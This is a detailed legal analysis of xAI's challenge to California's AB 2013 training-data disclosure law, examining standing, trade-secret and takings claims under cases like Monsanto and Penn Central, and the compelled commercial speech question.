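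The lab has found 80 summaries. It also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but lack one, including models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Citing the news outlet Euractiv, the lab reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

### What an illustrator could find out

Suppose an illustrator posted a drawing on her website in 2022 and wants to know whether Grok was trained on it. As Popular AI explains, an AB 2013 summary may give her a source and a collection period to check, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

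xAI's California summary barely helps. Her website is part of the "publicly available Internet", and the drawing was online throughout the period in which xAI collected data. The same is true of almost every picture on the web, and the summary doesn't mention images.

She can learn more from the EU summary. SpacexAI wrote that the images for Grok 4.5 included "certain visual art works", and named its crawler and the months it operated. If her website logs visitors, she could search the logs for that crawler. A match would show that it visited her page, though xAI might have filtered out the drawing before training. If she found no match, xAI could still have obtained a copy from someone else's dataset.

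If she had also posted the drawing on X, it would come from a source that xAI has named. She would get her clearest answer if she had opted out there, since xAI states that it does not train on X data from users who opt out. She would still have to take the company's word for it, and a copy on her own site could have ended up in the training data anyway.

For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, she could search Common Crawl's public index for her web address. But Common Crawl mostly stores the text and code of pages, and OpenAI wrote only that it used text from Common Crawl. A match would therefore be stronger evidence that her captions were used than that her drawing was. She would need access to the training datasets for a definite answer.

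### Whether California could reject xAI's summary

xAI labelled its disclosure as issued "pursuant to" AB 2013, yet it is suing because it fears the law requires more. The two positions are compatible. In xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argues that the law's vagueness invites arbitrary enforcement and pushes developers to disclose too much for fear of disclosing too little. On this view, posting a general summary was a precaution that may not protect xAI, because the attorney general could decide that "publicly available Internet data" is not a source.

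xAI has some reason to worry about its summary, but the clearest defects have little to do with secrets. It could correct topic 4 by adding "text, images, audio and video", which it has already published in Europe. It could correct topic 5 by stating whether any of its data is under copyright. A rival would learn nothing useful from either change. The trade-secret dispute would only arise if the state demanded named sources or a breakdown by dataset.

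California has also made that demand harder to justify. According to Popular AI, the state's lawyers told the Ninth Circuit that AB 2013 calls for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. If the state later sued xAI for failing to name its data suppliers, the company could cite those arguments in its defense. OpenAI and Anthropic would also have reason to object, since their summaries are just as general about sources.

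### The judge's question about enforcement

xAI sued before California had taken any action against it. A federal court can hear such a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which here means facing a credible threat of enforcement and not just disliking a law.

In January, Sokhansanj noted that California had not yet enforced AB 2013. But Popular AI reports that the state's Department of Justice had asked for money from a fund connected to the Unfair Competition Law to monitor and enforce the disclosure requirement. Legislative staff had expected the law to have no fiscal effect, so the request suggests that the department took enforcement more seriously than they did.

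Judge Bernal ordered the state to tell the court whether it planned any enforcement action. After the state responded, xAI told the judge on March 3 that the state had fallen short of its obligation to inform the court and the company of its plans, and again asked for an injunction (Weld, 2026, *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law*).

The state had good reasons to avoid a direct answer. A promise not to enforce the law against xAI would have signaled to every other developer that a page of generalities was enough. Calling xAI's summary inadequate would have supported the company's claim that the law requires sensitive details.

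Bernal denied the injunction the next day, but according to CAIDP, he found that xAI had standing, so the threat of enforcement was real enough for the company to sue. At the end of November, Popular AI still described an enforcement action as a possibility for developers.

### Why the threat matters for irreparable harm

xAI has already published its California summary, so if the summary revealed a secret, no court could make it secret again. An injunction could prevent only the harm from having to publish more.

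If California accepts xAI's existing summary, the company's trade secrets are safe and it needs little protection. If it doesn't, xAI must either publish more details or defend an enforcement action. As long as the state won't say which it will do, xAI can argue that it bears this risk every day and must decide again how much to disclose with each new model.

xAI's free-speech claim doesn't depend on the state's plans in the same way. If California may not compel the summary at all, then being made to publish it is already an injury, however harmless its contents. xAI's motion cites *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), in which the Supreme Court treated even a brief loss of First Amendment freedoms as irreparable. An injunction would let the company take the summary down and release new models without one.

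One could reply that xAI has complied for most of a year without visible damage. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports the state, argues that the disclosures are not unduly burdensome. In making that argument, it cites xAI's own disclosure and a February news report that valued the combined xAI and SpaceX at $1.25 trillion.

This is good evidence that a summary as general as xAI's does no harm. Hattingh (2026) similarly writes in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that it would be highly unusual for a company's trade secrets to include information as general as what OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed. But xAI's complaint is about the details it has withheld, and its experience so far can't show what would happen if it had to publish them. The valuation is even weaker evidence, since the company also launches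 rockets and its value depends on much besides Grok's training data.

xAI's European summaries weaken its argument more. Since July the company has told the world, Californians included, that it trains on X posts, when its crawler operated, and roughly how much data of each kind it uses. California can't cause irreparable harm by requiring facts that xAI has already published. The Ninth Circuit may give this little weight, because appeals courts normally judge an order on the evidence that the lower court had, and Bernal ruled four months before the first of those summaries appeared. If the case returns to him, xAI will probably have to show which details it has still kept secret and why AB 2013 would force it to reveal them.

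## Whether the law takes trade secrets without compensation

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Most cases under the clause concern land. Musser (2026) notes in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that patents may not count as property under the clause, but trade secrets do, as the Supreme Court held in 1984. The Court has not heard another trade secret takings case since.

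xAI's claim has four premises:

1. The sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets.
2. AB 2013 forces xAI to publish them.
3. Publication destroys xAI's right to exclude others from the information, which amounts to a taking.
4. California offers no payment.

xAI needs all four to win. Judge Bernal rejected the claim at the first.

### Whether xAI has a secret to protect

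California's Uniform Trade Secrets Act protects information that has independent economic value because it is not generally known, and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act is almost identical, but it also excludes information that others could readily find out by proper means. If a rival of Alder, the invented developer, could learn about its newspaper archive by phoning Ledger West and asking who else had a licence, the licence would probably not be a trade secret under federal law. California's definition does not mention ease of discovery, though a defendant can still raise it.

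A combination can be a trade secret even if its parts are public. xAI cited *O2 Micro v. Monolithic Power Systems* (2006), in which a federal court in California accepted that public information "combined in a novel way" could qualify. Anyone can crawl the web or read a local newspaper, but a rival would not know that Alder had mixed the two in a certain proportion, or that the mixture had worked.

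This also answers CAIDP's objection that xAI claims secrecy over personal data and copyrighted works it got from other people. xAI's choice of a newspaper as training data can be a secret even if xAI doesn't own the newspaper. Its motion cites *Abba Rubber v. Seaquist* (1991), a California case about customer lists. Such a list can be a trade secret because it shows a competitor which businesses buy the product, even though the businesses themselves aren't secret.

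The company supported its motion with declarations from two witnesses, Stanley and Barrett. Barrett said that, besides the confidentiality agreements and access limits, xAI stores its datasets in places known only to people who need them, runs security alerts, and stages simulated breaches. California courts have found less extensive measures reasonable. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), these included telling employees that a secret existed, limiting access to those who needed it, and controlling entry to the plant.

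xAI used Stanley's evidence to argue that Grok's high benchmark scores showed the value of its datasets, since the company had started late. This evidence is weaker, because the scores could equally reflect computing power or good engineering. xAI also pointed out that courts hearing copyright suits against AI companies have restricted access to training data. But those orders protect the data itself, and AB 2013 only requires a description of it.

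Bernal accepted that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets" (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026, *Trade Secrets 2026*), but objected that xAI had written about the industry and not about itself. According to PPC Land's (2026) account of his reasoning, the complaint conceded that many AI companies' datasets overlap and argued that the differences matter competitively. But xAI never alleged that it used any unique dataset, that its datasets were meaningfully larger or smaller than its rivals', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The Ninth Circuit requires the owner of a trade secret to identify it precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the field, and xAI had not done so.

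The motion has the same weakness. Its central sentence on value begins "So long as xAI uses datasets that its competitors do not", which leaves open whether xAI does. Three weeks after the ruling, xAI filed an amicus brief (a brief from a non-party) asking the Supreme Court to review a drug-pricing decision. In *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), xAI refers to "the unique datasets it uses to train its AI models". That is the allegation Bernal found missing, but the brief gives no example or evidence to support it.

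xAI does face a real difficulty, because describing a secret in a public complaint destroys it. Courts deal with this problem regularly. A company can file a sealed declaration that only the judge and the other side's lawyers may read. It can also describe a secret publicly without giving it away, for instance by alleging that it holds exclusive licences to several archives and that AB 2013 would make it name them. xAI could have alleged that much without naming a single publisher.

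Uniqueness is harder to prove than secrecy. To show that no competitor uses a dataset, xAI would have to know what its competitors use, and they keep that secret too. An exclusive licence would prove uniqueness for one source, but not for a mixture of public ones. The statutes don't require uniqueness, because they protect information that is not "generally known", and two companies can independently hold the same secret. If Bernal meant that xAI had to allege a unique dataset, he required too much. He more likely meant that xAI had based its case on differences between companies and then identified none.

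xAI could also argue that it is too early to require it to identify its trade secrets precisely. In *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech* (2025), which xAI's motion cites on another point, the Ninth Circuit held that federal law does not require a plaintiff to do this before the parties exchange evidence. Whether the plaintiff has identified them precisely enough is usually decided later in the case. But Quintara was bringing an ordinary suit against a competitor, while xAI asked a court to suspend a state law before trial. To get that relief, xAI had to show at that early stage that it would probably win.

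According to Nathan and colleagues, Bernal found the claim unlikely to succeed "based on the Complaint as pled", so xAI can repair the defect by amending its complaint. However, it could no longer claim as secret what it has since published in Europe.

### Whether AB 2013 reaches the secret

California disputes the second premise. The state told the court on February 2 that the law does not require companies to disclose trade secrets, as reported in MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). If companies can write a high-level summary without revealing any trade secrets, the law does not take any.

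In Hattingh's hypothetical example, xAI has invented a rule for filtering data that makes training much more efficient. AB 2013 would require xAI to state that it filters its data, which every developer does, but the rule would stay secret. xAI could also keep secret how it divides data between pre-training and later stages, since none of the twelve topics covers it. Trade secrets tend to be specifics, such as a recipe or manufacturing instructions, because those let a competitor copy the result.

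xAI's cleaning methods and dataset sizes therefore look fairly safe. The names of its sources are more exposed, because a company that has licensed an obscure archive could reasonably read "sources or owners" as an instruction to name it.

xAI's motion is cautious on this point too. It argues that the first four topics "appear to compel" the disclosure of secrets, and that the yes-or-no topics would do so only if they demand more than a yes or no. So xAI is objecting to a reading of the law that the state has disclaimed. A court that adopted the state's reading could reject the takings claim and still leave xAI with most of what it wants, which is permission to keep its sources vague.

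Sokhansanj suggests how the claim could survive even if the attorney general treats the OpenAI and Anthropic summaries as adequate. xAI would have to show that an equally general summary would harm it in a way that theirs didn't harm them. That seems unlikely but possible. Listing "licensed publishers" as a data source could reveal a good deal about a company that everyone believed had no suppliers, even though it would reveal nothing about a company with fifty.

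At the February hearing, xAI compared its training data to ingredients, according to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026). The comparison may help California more than xAI, because food companies list their ingredients on the packet but keep the quantities and method secret. xAI warned the Supreme Court that even Coca-Cola's secret formula is now at risk of forced disclosure. But every can of Coca-Cola already lists its ingredients, and labelling rules let the company describe the valuable part only as "natural flavors". A high-level summary of training data could leave out the valuable details in much the same way.

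### Whether publication is automatically a taking

If xAI proves it has a secret that AB 2013 would expose, there are two ways to show that the exposure is a taking. Some government actions are automatically takings, or takings "per se", however good the government's reason and however small the owner's loss. Courts judge other actions by weighing several factors.

xAI would prefer the automatic rule, and bases its argument on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California had required farms to let union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held that this was a per se taking, because the state had appropriated the owners' right to exclude people from their property. xAI reasons that the right to exclude matters even more for a trade secret. A farmer who has to admit organisers still has a farm, but the owner of a published secret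 has no secret left.

The analogy works well for the owner's loss but less well for the government's gain. California took access to the farms and gave it to the organisers, whereas a trade secret ceases to exist once it is published. For this reason, Hattingh calls the fit with traditional takings law "a bit awkward", and he knows of nobody who has won a per se claim over a trade secret. xAI responds by citing *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), in which the government made some suppliers' liens on unfinished boats worthless. The Supreme Court found a taking because the suppliers had property before the government acted and none afterwards.

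A regulation can also be a per se taking if it eliminates all economically beneficial use of the property. Whether AB 2013 does that depends on what the property is. If it is a newspaper archive, the archive would keep most of its value because xAI could still train models on it after naming it. But if the property is the secret that xAI uses the archive, publication destroys all of the secret's value. Courts have mostly applied this rule to land and have not settled whether it covers other property.

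xAI's larger problem is in the Ninth Circuit's own case law. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a panel of that court rejected the idea that the per se rules cover intangible property such as trade secrets. xAI itself describes the ruling this way, and complains that the judges dismissed the idea "out of hand". One panel's published decision binds later panels, so xAI probably cannot win on this theory unless the Supreme Court or a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges overrules *Stolfi*. The per se section of its January motion doesn't mention the case.

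### The three-factor test

Without a per se rule, xAI has to rely on *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978). The owners of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower above it, and the city refused because the station was a landmark. The Supreme Court found no taking. It weighed three factors that courts still use: the regulation's economic impact on the owner, how far it interferes with reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action.

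xAI does best on economic impact, provided that it has a secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the decision that recognised trade secrets as property, the Supreme Court held that their value lies in the competitive advantage of exclusive access. It doesn't matter that the owner can still use the information after everyone else has it.

But the Court added a limit in a footnote that would matter for AB 2013. If disclosure hurts a company because customers learn something bad about its product, that loss is not a taking of a trade secret. Suppose Alder's summary revealed that it trained on users' private conversations, and a third of its customers left. Alder could claim compensation only for the advantage it lost when competitors learned its methods, not for the loss of those customers. That advantage may be worth much less than the lost business, and it is harder to measure.

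On the character of the action, xAI argues that AB 2013 applies to every developer regardless of public need, gives no way to mark information as confidential, and mostly helps competitors. It says consumers care about how well a model performs and could not judge that from a list of datasets.

That underrates the people who read such documents on consumers' behalf. Hattingh points out that collection dates can show where a model's knowledge is out of date, and that knowing the sources helps researchers judge whether test questions leaked into the training data, which would inflate the model's scores. Sources also matter for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material online to corrupt the models that learn from it. Hattingh sees this as a reason for disclosure, since outsiders could assess the risk, while Musser sees it as a reason for secrecy, since attackers would know where to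 plant the material. Both are right, and whether disclosure helps outsiders more than attackers depends on how specific the summary is.

Hattingh also concedes to xAI that the public benefit of disclosure is less obvious than it is for food ingredients, and that the state could have met some of the need by having companies report confidentially to a regulator. Courts give states more leeway when a regulation protects public health, but legislators presented AB 2013 mainly as a law about consumer choice.

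xAI goes further and argues that helping its competitors is not a "public use" at all. If that were right, California could not take the secrets even if it paid for them. *Monsanto* is squarely against it. The pesticide law in that case let later applicants rely on the first company's research, so the most direct beneficiaries were its competitors. The Court still found a public use, because Congress wanted to avoid duplicated research and increase competition.

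### What the law had promised Monsanto

The remaining factor, expectations, decided *Monsanto* and would probably decide xAI's case. To sell a pesticide in the United States, a company had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit research on its effects on health and the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on such research. In 1978 Congress amended the law so that the agency could use one company's data when considering another's application, and could publish much of the health and safety data. Monsanto sued, and a trial court blocked the provisions.

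The Supreme Court agreed that the data was property to the extent that Missouri law protected it as a trade secret. It then divided the data by when Monsanto had submitted it.

| Submitted | What the law provided at the time | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before October 1972 | No promise that the EPA would keep the data secret or refrain from using it | No taking |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the EPA could not disclose it or use it for others without permission | Disclosure or use could be a taking |
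| From October 1978 | The amended law stated how the EPA could use and disclose the data | No taking |

For the latest period, the Court reasoned that Monsanto knew the conditions and submitted its data anyway in exchange for a registration. For the earliest period, it found no promise of secrecy that Monsanto could rely on. A general statute punished federal employees who leaked trade secrets, but the majority did not treat it as a guarantee. It also said that the public had long been concerned about the pesticide industry and the government had long regulated it, so a company should have seen that the government might come to favour disclosure. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about publication of the early data because she thought the leak statute had given Monsanto a reasonable expectation of secrecy.

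The division by dates also undermines xAI's per se theory. Publication would have destroyed the secrecy of all the data, whenever Monsanto submitted it. If that alone were a taking, Monsanto would have won for all three periods. The Supreme Court had already applied a per se rule in *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), to a cable company's equipment on the roof of an apartment building. This contradicts xAI's explanation for the result, which is that courts in 1984 analysed every takings claim under *Penn Central*.

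### Applying the dates to xAI

xAI began work in the spring of 2023, so AB 2013's reach back to January 2022 matters to it only because it brings in Grok-1 and Grok-2, which xAI released before the law existed.

| Period | Grok models released | State of the law | Closest period in *Monsanto* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring 2023 to January 2024 | Grok-1 (limited release) | Ordinary trade secret law, and no bill | Before October 1972 |
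| January to September 2024 | Grok-2 | AB 2013 pending | Before October 1972, with a warning |
| September 28, 2024 to the end of 2025 | Grok-3 and Grok-4 | AB 2013 signed but not yet in force | From October 1978 |
| Since January 2026 | Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 | AB 2013 in force | From October 1978 |

None of xAI's work falls in a period like the one for which Monsanto won, because California never promised AI developers that it would keep their training data secret. xAI relies instead on state and federal trade secret statutes, which it expected to protect its work. Those statutes mainly stop competitors and former employees from stealing secrets. They don't guarantee that a legislature will never require disclosure, and the Court's treatment of the early data in *Monsanto* suggests that such general protection is not enough.

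Still, xAI's position in 2023 was better than Monsanto's before 1972 in two ways. Monsanto had given its research to the government, and the dispute was about what the government could do with it, whereas xAI had given California nothing. Pesticides were also already heavily regulated, and the Court relied on that history when it rejected Monsanto's early claims. California cannot point to a similar history for Grok-1, because almost nobody regulated generative AI in early 2023.

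In a passage of its February opposition that xAI quotes, the state argued that although generative AI is novel, the company "should have expected that it would face increased regulatory scrutiny". Hattingh agrees, because in 2023 the rules for AI were still at an early stage, there was no tradition of protecting high-level summaries of training data, and California already required disclosures about products from cookware to pesticides.

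If courts applied this argument without limits, companies in heavily regulated industries would have no protected expectations because they should foresee more rules, and companies in new industries would have none because they should foresee the first ones. xAI is right to ask which companies would still have protected expectations. A sensible limit would be to ask whether a company could foresee this kind of disclosure. That test helps the state because AB 2013's requirements are modest. A developer in 2023 could hardly have been surprised by a duty to describe its data in general terms, though it might fairly have been surprised by a duty to name every supplier.

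xAI's claim of surprise is much weaker for Grok-3 and later models, because it released them knowing what the law would require. But Grok-3 came out less than five months after the governor signed the bill, and xAI had presumably gathered much of the training data earlier. It may also still be using an archive that it licensed in 2023. xAI could argue that it invested in the archive before the law existed, and California could answer that xAI chose to use it in a new model afterwards. *Monsanto* doesn't resolve this, because each piece of research in that case had a single submission date.

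California can also argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, as it was of registering Monsanto's pesticides. Hattingh finds this weaker for models that xAI had released before the law, because the company could no longer decline the bargain. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which xAI's motion doesn't cite, makes the argument harder even for new models. In that case, about a federal programme that took part of farmers' raisin crops, the Supreme Court refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could trade for property. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about a licence to sell dangerous pesticides. California doesn't license chatbot developers, so a court would have to decide whether the right to offer a chatbot is more like the pesticide licence or the right to sell raisins.

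### Cigarettes in Massachusetts and drug prices in Oregon

According to Musser, only one court has ever struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Massachusetts and neighbouring states, did so in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). The law made tobacco companies report each brand's ingredients in descending order of quantity, and it let the state publish the lists if doing so might reduce risks to public health. The two judges in the majority disagreed about why the law was a taking. One thought that publishing a trade secret destroys the property completely and is therefore a per se taking. The other would have limited that rule to land, but found that the law failed the *Penn Central* test.

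*Reilly* is useful to xAI because the ingredient lists were not complete recipes, yet, as xAI quotes the opinion, they would "make it much easier to reverse engineer" the companies' secrets. A developer could similarly argue that its sources, dates and types of data are revealing together even if no single answer is. The First Circuit also wanted a state that completely destroys valuable trade secrets to show more than "a possible beneficial effect." But Massachusetts required companies to list every added ingredient in each brand, in order, and nothing in AB 2013 clearly demands such detail.

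*Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit's drug-pricing case, reached the opposite result. Oregon required drug manufacturers to report how they set certain prices. The state then published the information, except for trade secrets that the public interest did not require it to disclose. The court rejected the argument that this was a per se taking, then applied *Penn Central*. As xAI recounts the opinion, the court found that manufacturers in a highly regulated industry could not reasonably expect their pricing information to stay secret. The character of the law also favoured Oregon, partly because it involved no physical invasion of property.

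xAI told the Supreme Court that this analysis "never accounted for" the fact that trade secrets get their value from secrecy. In January it had quoted the same opinion to Bernal as recognising that disclosure "entirely extinguish[es]" a trade secret's value. The two statements are hard to square. Its better objection concerns expectations. *Monsanto* found reasonable expectations for the data from 1972 to 1978, although pesticides were heavily regulated then too, so regulation alone cannot defeat a claim. But xAI leaves out the other half of the decision. Monsanto had an explicit promise in those years, and for the earlier data, where it had none, the history of regulation counted against it.

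*Stolfi*, unlike *Reilly*, binds the judges in xAI's appeal, but it doesn't decide the *Penn Central* question because Oregon's law differs from AB 2013. Some differences favor xAI. Drug companies had been regulated for generations, while AI developers had not. Oregon also considered trade secrets case by case before publishing anything, whereas AB 2013 makes developers publish directly and contains no trade secret exemption. Another difference favors California, which requires only a summary, while Oregon demanded a detailed account of pricing decisions.

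### Whether xAI should get money or an injunction

The Takings Clause allows the government to take property if it pays for it. This is a problem for xAI even if it wins every other point, because it has asked the court to block the law and has not asked for money.

In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court set aside the injunction because Monsanto could seek compensation from the federal government after any taking. Monsanto first had to try the pesticide law's arbitration scheme, through which later applicants paid for using the data. AB 2013 has no similar provision. Musser advises legislators to include one in AI disclosure laws, since a court is less likely to strike down a statute that provides for compensation.

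The modern rule comes from *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019). Rose Mary Knick owned 90 acres in Pennsylvania that were said to contain a small family graveyard, and the township ordered owners of such land to let the public in during the day. The Supreme Court held that she could sue in federal court without first seeking payment through state procedures, because a taking violates the Constitution as soon as it happens without payment. The Court added that courts should not block a taking as long as owners have an adequate way to obtain compensation afterwards.

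xAI argued that California may not enforce AB 2013 because the statute "does not contemplate any means" of compensation. Under *Knick* that is probably not enough. A statute need not contain its own payment scheme if the owner can sue for the money in another way, and California's constitution requires compensation for private property that the state takes or damages for public use. An owner can claim it in state court through a lawsuit called inverse condemnation. There is little law on how such a suit would work for trade secrets, and xAI would have to prove the value of a secret that no longer existed.

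xAI does have a reply. Knick sued a township, and federal courts can order local governments to pay damages. States are generally immune from such orders, and the Ninth Circuit held in *Seven Up Pete Venture v. Schweitzer* (2008) that the immunity covers takings claims. The federal court that xAI chose therefore cannot award it compensation from California. Even so, *Knick* asks whether a remedy exists, and one in state court may be adequate.

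The motion cites *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Williams* (2023) instead of *Knick*. Minnesota had required manufacturers to give free insulin to some patients. The Eighth Circuit allowed the drug makers to seek an order blocking the law, because they would otherwise have had to file repeated compensation suits as they handed over more insulin. xAI could make the same argument about having to post a new summary with every model. The argument is less persuasive for secrets than for insulin, because a company can lose a particular secret only once and would need a new lawsuit only when a new model exposed a new secret.

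*Knick* also makes *Reilly* a less reliable guide. The First Circuit blocked the Massachusetts law partly because it provided no compensation, but a court today would first ask whether the tobacco companies could have sued the state for it.

Bernal did not need to decide any of this because he found that xAI had not identified a secret. If xAI fixes that defect, the remedy could become its biggest obstacle, a problem specific to the takings claim. A company that proves a free-speech violation is entitled to have it stopped, and the state cannot cure the violation by paying, as it might be able to do for a taking.

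### The takings claim after March

That may help explain why xAI's emphasis has changed. In its January motion, takings came first and filled about eight pages, compared with three for free speech. In the brief it sent to the Supreme Court on March 26, nine days after it appealed, free speech filled about sixteen pages and takings fewer than five. The company said the takings ruling in *Stolfi* "makes things worse", but didn't present it as the main reason to hear the case. Bernal's order also gave xAI good reason to shift, since he found a "distinct possibility" of success only on the speech claim.

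The trade-secret argument continued in the Ninth Circuit. Popular AI reported that California's lawyers answered it there too, saying that xAI had not identified a specific secret. According to CAIDP, intellectual property scholars working with a clinic at New York University's law school were among those planning to support the state. But Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argued only about free speech in its July brief, and used xAI's comparison of data to ingredients only to argue that the required summary resembles an ordinary product label.

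## Whether the required summary counts as commercial speech

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. If a law orders someone to say something in particular, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which means the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive that test. Commercial speech gets less protection, so if AB 2013's summary is commercial speech, California only has to satisfy an easier test, either *Central Hudson* or *Zauderer*.

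xAI's argument for strict scrutiny has three premises:

1. A summary of facts is speech, so a law that requires one compels speech.
2. AB 2013 dictates what the summary must cover, and favours some viewpoints over others.
3. The summary is not commercial speech.

The dispute is mostly about whether the summary is commercial speech, because courts already accept that factual statements are speech and that a list of required topics dictates content.

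### Why facts count

xAI's papers rely mainly on three Supreme Court decisions. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a North Carolina law that required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what percentage of their recent collections had reached the charities. Although the figure was true and useful, the Court reasoned that making people say something they would have left out changes the content of their speech. It added that even if the figure alone was commercial speech, the fundraisers had to give it during an appeal for a cause, and such appeals have full protection.

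In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), Massachusetts courts had ordered the organisers of a St. Patrick's Day parade to let a gay group march under its own banner. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed because the organisers were entitled to choose what their parade expressed. It said in passing that people are protected from having to state opinions and also facts they "would rather avoid".

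In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), known as *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court found that another California law probably violated the First Amendment. The law required licensed clinics for pregnant women, some of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortions. In its January motion, xAI overstates the ruling by saying the Court held that the notice triggered strict scrutiny. The Court said that laws compelling particular content normally face strict scrutiny, but it didn't choose a test because the notice failed even intermediate scrutiny.

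The notice in *NIFLA* had nothing to do with the services the clinics themselves provided. The majority also said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products, and this is the sentence in the opinion that helps California most. In a footnote to its Supreme Court brief in the Oregon drug-pricing case, xAI acknowledges the exception for warnings but doesn't mention the one for products.

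California therefore can't defend AB 2013 just by pointing out that the required disclosures are factual. xAI's reason for staying silent doesn't matter either. The company told the Supreme Court that a business may value silence even more than speech, because talking about its training data would help its rivals. xAI has to prove that it owns a trade secret for its takings claim, but it can object on speech grounds to publishing information that was never secret.

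### Whether the law favours a viewpoint

AB 2013 dictates content, since it lists twelve topics the summary must cover. Every disclosure law is content-based in this sense, including one that requires a biscuit maker to disclose peanuts, so the question is whether the exception for commercial speech applies.

Viewpoint discrimination is a more serious accusation, because courts are suspicious of such discrimination even in commercial settings. xAI bases its accusation on the law's exemptions and on legislators' interest in bias.

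xAI's motion argues that by exempting some systems for security, aircraft and national defence, California treats their training data as important enough to keep secret, while data for a creative-writing model gets no such respect. It cites *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), in which the Supreme Court warned that a rule based on the purpose of speech can be a disguised rule about its content.

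The argument that the exemptions discriminate by viewpoint is weak, because they depend on what a system does. A developer of aircraft software can qualify whatever its opinions are. The distinction could be called a preference for certain subjects, but it is hard to see how treating a creative-writing model differently from an autopilot favors a viewpoint.

xAI argued that pressure on a model's training data is indirect pressure on its output. As evidence that California intended such pressure, it quoted the phrase "implicit and explicit biases" from a Senate analysis. Judge Bernal traced the phrase to the California Labor Federation, not the statute. In the order excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy, he also found nothing in the law to suggest that California was trying to change models' output. Someone might want to know for nonpolitical reasons whether a developer trained a model on certain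 medical data, for example. Some people may use the summaries to avoid models they consider politically biased, but he thought consumers were entitled to do so.

Bernal was right about the phrase, but his correction doesn't defeat the argument. xAI also quotes a separate statement in the same Senate analysis that transparency would help to "identify and mitigate biases". Legislative staff wrote those words to explain the bill, so California can't attribute them to a lobby group.

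They are still weaker evidence than the Supreme Court had in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the case xAI relies on for this point. Vermont had restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing records to drug companies for use in marketing. The Court found discrimination partly because the legislature had complained, in findings written into the act, that the companies' marketing was one-sided. AB 2013 has no statement of purpose, as xAI concedes. "Bias" in a staff analysis could also mean many things besides political bias, such as a medical model performing badly on patients who were rare in its training data.

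If changing what companies do were enough to trigger strict scrutiny, almost every effective disclosure law would face it. A restaurant that has to print calorie counts may change its recipes, just as a developer that has to describe its training data may drop a source that would embarrass it.

### What makes speech commercial

The Supreme Court usually defines commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction. A page about the sources of Grok's training data doesn't fit that definition, because it doesn't propose a transaction the way "Subscribe to Grok today" does.

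Speech that mixes promotion with other information can also count as commercial. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), a condom manufacturer wanted to mail pamphlets that discussed sexually transmitted diseases and also promoted its products. The Court classed them as commercial because they were advertisements, they mentioned a product, and the company had an economic motive for sending them. No single feature was enough by itself.

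According to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, xAI told the Ninth Circuit that its summary fails this test too, because the company has no economic motive to publish one. xAI went further at the Supreme Court, arguing that the lenient rules for commercial speech don't apply unless a company is already speaking. On this view, California could make Alder, the invented chatbot developer, correct a misleading advertisement about its training data, but couldn't make Alder discuss the data if the company had said nothing about it.

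California replies that the summary gives people facts about a product they might use. "That is classic commercial speech", Bonta told the Ninth Circuit, as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). His supporters add that requiring an economic motive would make no sense for compelled disclosures, because a food company, for example, has no economic reason to announce how much saturated fat is in its products, which is why the law has to require it. They also point out that xAI quoted *United States v. United Foods* (2001) selectively. The company cited the case for the narrow definition but left out the word "usually" from the Court's statement that commercial speech is "usually defined" that way.

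This dispute stems from a disagreement about whom the First Amendment protects. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites the legal scholar Robert Post, who argues that courts protect commercial speech mainly because it informs listeners. If so, a law that makes companies provide accurate information serves the same purpose. xAI argues that companies have their own right to decide what to say, and that customers' curiosity doesn't override it. The Supreme Court has made statements supporting each view, but the judges deciding xAI's appeal must also follow two recent Ninth Circuit decisions, one of which xAI much prefers.

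### The social media law

xAI's preferred decision is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The plaintiff was Musk's social network, and the defendant was the same attorney general.

In 2022 California enacted AB 587, which required large social media companies to post their terms of service and to submit reports twice a year to the attorney general, who would publish them. Each company had to state whether its terms defined five categories of content (hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalisation, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference) and provide any definitions. It also had to describe how it moderated such content and report how many posts it had flagged or acted on.

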